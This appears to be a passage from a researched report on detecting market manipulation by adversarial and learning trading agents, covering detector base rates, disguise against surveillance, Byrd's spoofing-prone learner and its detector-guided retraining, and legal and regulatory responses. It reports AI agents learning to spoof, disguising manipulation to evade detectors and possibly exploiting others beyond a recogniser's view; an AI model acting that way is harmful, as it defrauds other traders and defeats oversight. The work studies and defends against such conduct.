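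Testing a detector only on past cases can make it look much better than it is. Suppose a market contains 60 crude manipulators and 40 subtle ones, and the authorities have only caught crude ones. A detector finds 95% of the crude manipulators and 10% of the subtle ones. Its recall on past cases would be 95%. In the real market, it would find 61 of the 100 manipulators, and nobody would know about the other 39.

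Artificial labels have a similar limitation, because researchers model them on known cases. None of the four detectors in the table was tested on an agent that had learned by trial and error how to exploit another program. Byrd later applied his recogniser to a learning trader, but that trader had learned the familiar form of spoofing.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose an exchange examines 10,000 account-days (one account's activity on one day), ten of which involve adversarial agents. A detector with 95% recall finds 9.5 of the ten on average. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 innocent account-days, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct.

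The next table repeats the calculation with a lower false-alarm rate and with the rates that two of the studies measured. Those two studies classified short sequences of orders or market data instead of whole days, so their rows are only illustrations.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
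| Example with fewer false alarms | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Tuccella and colleagues, average | 84% | 35% | 8.4 | 3,497 | 0.2% |
| Byrd, simulated market | About 100% | 0.007% | 10 | 0.7 | 93% |

The 40% precision that Lin and Yang measured would also fall if manipulation were rarer than in their test. If artificial spoofing made up 5% of their test data, their detector's false-alarm rate would be about 7%. At that rate, if one case in a thousand were spoofing, about 1% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

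Investigating false alerts costs money. If the 10,000 account-days are one day's trading by 10,000 accounts, the detector in the first row produces about 110 alerts a day. At two hours per alert, an exchange would need about 27 people working eight-hour days to examine them all. It would probably raise the threshold instead and miss more attacks.

Repeated alerts are stronger evidence than single ones. If false alarms were independent, an innocent account with a 1% chance of an alert each day would have about a 0.1% chance of three or more in 20 trading days. An agent that attacked every day would almost certainly have at least three. But false alarms are not independent, because a legitimate market maker whose way of trading sets off an alert one day will probably set off another the next.

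A victim that screened its own data would face the same problem. The detectors that Nehemya and colleagues tested on altered price feeds either missed the attack or raised many false alarms. A trading program that stopped for every false alarm would give up legitimate profits, as CGTA did when it switched off its algorithms.

### Does disguise work?

A manipulator can also adapt to the detector. Wang and Wellman simulated a contest in which a program disguised known manipulation and the researchers then retrained the detector on the disguised versions. The disguised versions almost always evaded the existing detector, but the retrained detector found every one. After three rounds, however, the manipulation had only 22% of its original effect on the price, compared with 15% for an honest market maker's orders.

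At that point, the misleading orders no longer increased the manipulator's profit, and it earned about as much as a trader who made the same genuine trades without them. A detector can therefore protect a market without catching anyone, by forcing manipulators to behave in ways that do little harm.

Wang and Wellman caution that a cleverer disguise might preserve more of the manipulation's effect. Their manipulator also had to persuade traders in general that demand had changed, which is difficult to do inconspicuously. An adversarial agent that exploits a peculiarity of one model might not need to do this. Disguise might then weaken its attack much less, but none of these experiments tested whether it would.

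Alerts are also easier to avoid in a simulation than in a real market. When Nandi and colleagues moved their tuned strategies from simulated to recorded price paths, the strategies often set off alerts they had previously avoided.

### How noticeable are the known attacks?

Miot called his adversary's actions "difficult to notice", but an exchange could find the adversary just by counting orders per account.

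Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary would attract attention because it lost between 14% and 43% of its budget in a day. Surveillance rules designed to flag suspicious profits might miss such an account, but its broker would notice the losses and probably demand more money or stop the trading.

The fixed schedules of orders that Goldblum and colleagues computed support Miot's description better. They added only about 1% to the displayed quantity, so a rule that flags unusually large orders would miss them. But an attacker who used one schedule many times would leave a repeating pattern under its account, and an exchange could search for such patterns without knowing which model they were meant to fool.

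The strategies in Cartea and colleagues' model would probably be the hardest to identify. Their market maker sometimes placed a large order that it was willing to have filled, then offered shares on the other side. Honest market makers also trade on both sides and cancel orders, so an investigator could identify the sequence but would struggle to tell manipulation from a sensible response to changing prices.

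Real cases do not show that detection is quick enough to prevent harm. The Oslo exchange's surveillance system raised alarms while the Norwegians were trading against Timber Hill, but the trading continued for months. In the Oystacher case, the CFTC filed its complaint almost four years after the earliest trading it covered, even though the orders were large and the victims had complained.

### Training a trader not to spoof

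A firm can run a detector on its own agent before the agent reaches a market. After Byrd's trading agent learned to spoof, he trained new versions using the score from a spoofing detector, which ranges from 0 for normal activity to 1 for apparent spoofing.

In the first method, Byrd multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the score, so a sale after activity with a score of 0.9 earned a tenth of its normal reward. In the second, the recogniser scored each possible next action together with the trader's previous 19 actions, and actions that would complete a suspicious sequence became less likely.

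| Trader | Average recogniser score | Average daily profit | Average daily loss of traders who follow the imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that could not cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Learner with reranked actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Both methods greatly reduced apparent spoofing. They also eliminated the learner's rare but very large losses, which Byrd suspects came from misleading orders that traded by accident. A firm might therefore want this kind of training for commercial as well as legal reasons.

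A low score does not show that the trading was harmless. The guided learners still earned about 50 times as much as the learner that could not cancel orders, and the traders who followed the order-book imbalance lost almost 50 times as much. Part of the difference may come from legitimate waiting orders, which the restricted learner could not place. The guided learners may also have exploited the imbalance traders in ways that were new to the recogniser. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can prevent only behaviour that the recogniser detects, and recommends combining several detectors.

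### What a supervisor would have to prove

An alert may identify an account, but a supervisor must then show that its owner broke a rule. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, which bans spoofing in US futures markets, the supervisor must show that the trader meant to cancel the order before it could be filled. In a criminal case, according to Thomson Reuters, prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the trader acted knowingly.

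Courts have made spoofing cases easier to bring. Kobre's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* describes three Seventh Circuit decisions that settled disputed questions largely in the government's favour. But the law against spoofing does not cover shares, so authorities have to use more general rules against fraud and manipulation. Milbank counted only four people whom US prosecutors had charged with spoofing in securities since 2011.

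Intent is easier to prove when a person designed the strategy. Michael Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to work as a decoy. A firm that trains an agent only to make money gives no such instruction. The agent may learn to place and cancel orders because doing so earned more in training, without anyone at the firm planning or even noticing it.

Byrd notes that, under CFTC guidance, reckless trading does not count as spoofing, so a firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident might not violate that provision. The firm could still violate Rule 180.1, the CFTC's general rule against fraud and manipulation, which covers reckless as well as intentional deception. And once an exchange had warned the firm about the pattern, managers who left the agent running could no longer say they did not know about it.

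The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK has kept in its own law, depends more on effects. It prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it explicitly mentions algorithmic strategies. A supervisor seeking an administrative penalty does not have to prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders. The trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. Criminal penalties under a related EU directive require intent.

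The EU approach suits learned strategies better, but a supervisor must still explain why a signal was misleading. If an agent is willing to trade on all its orders, its owner can argue that the orders represent genuine supply and demand. The Norwegian judges rejected a similar argument, accepting that real purchases could send misleading signals, but they acquitted the traders for other reasons. An attack that confuses only one program would be a harder case, because other traders might see nothing misleading in the orders.

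Past spoofing cases may be a poor guide to detecting adversarial agents. *The legal and economic implications from recent UK spoofing cases* (2021) says that UK regulators appeared to decide what counted as spoofing by relying on features the cases shared. A learned strategy might cause the same harm without those features.

A regulator with the agent's software could get better evidence by retraining the agent in two simulated markets, one where other traders respond to displayed orders and one where they ignore them. Retraining would be necessary because a finished agent might simply keep behaving as it did before. If the agent learned to place large orders only where others responded, those orders were probably profitable because they influenced other traders. Similarly, the manipulation in Mizuta's experiment disappeared when the program's trades no longer affected prices. The regulator's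 test could show why the orders were profitable, but a court would still have to decide whether the owner was responsible.

The firm's own records would help with that decision, because they could show what reward the agent received, which tests the firm ran, which alerts it saw and how it responded. Without such records, a regulator may be able to describe how the agent behaved but not what the firm's managers knew.

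### What regulators have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a report on AI in the financial system, that as firms give trading models more autonomy, the models might identify and exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies. They might also contribute to market manipulation without their managers intending it or knowing about it. The committee presented these as possible risks, not as something it had observed.

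In its consultation report *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, listed malicious use among the main risks of AI. It also found that firms were using AI for surveillance and compliance. Some of its members were applying existing rules to AI, while others were writing new ones.

European regulators expect firms to do much of the detection themselves. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA asks firms to consider new tests after they retrain a model, and in its 2025 review, the FCA examined whether firms' controls would catch misconduct. The Market Abuse Regulation also requires exchanges and firms that arrange trades to monitor orders and report suspicious ones. They can file a report if they have reasonable suspicion, without first proving intent.

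US agencies had less specific plans at the end of 2025. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) reports that the SEC, the CFTC and other financial regulators were discussing AI risks and supervisory controls. The SEC's 2026 proposal to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail would change who controls the trading data but not what the CFTC must prove in a spoofing case.

Kurshan and colleagues propose four layers of automated oversight. Software beside each trading model would block prohibited behaviour within milliseconds, and a second layer would monitor all of a firm's models. Regulators would run their own programs on anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would check the system. The regulators' programs could link one firm's unexplained losses to another firm's orders, which neither a victim nor an exchange can easily do alone. But firms would have to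 share data about how their models behave, and a leak would help attackers.
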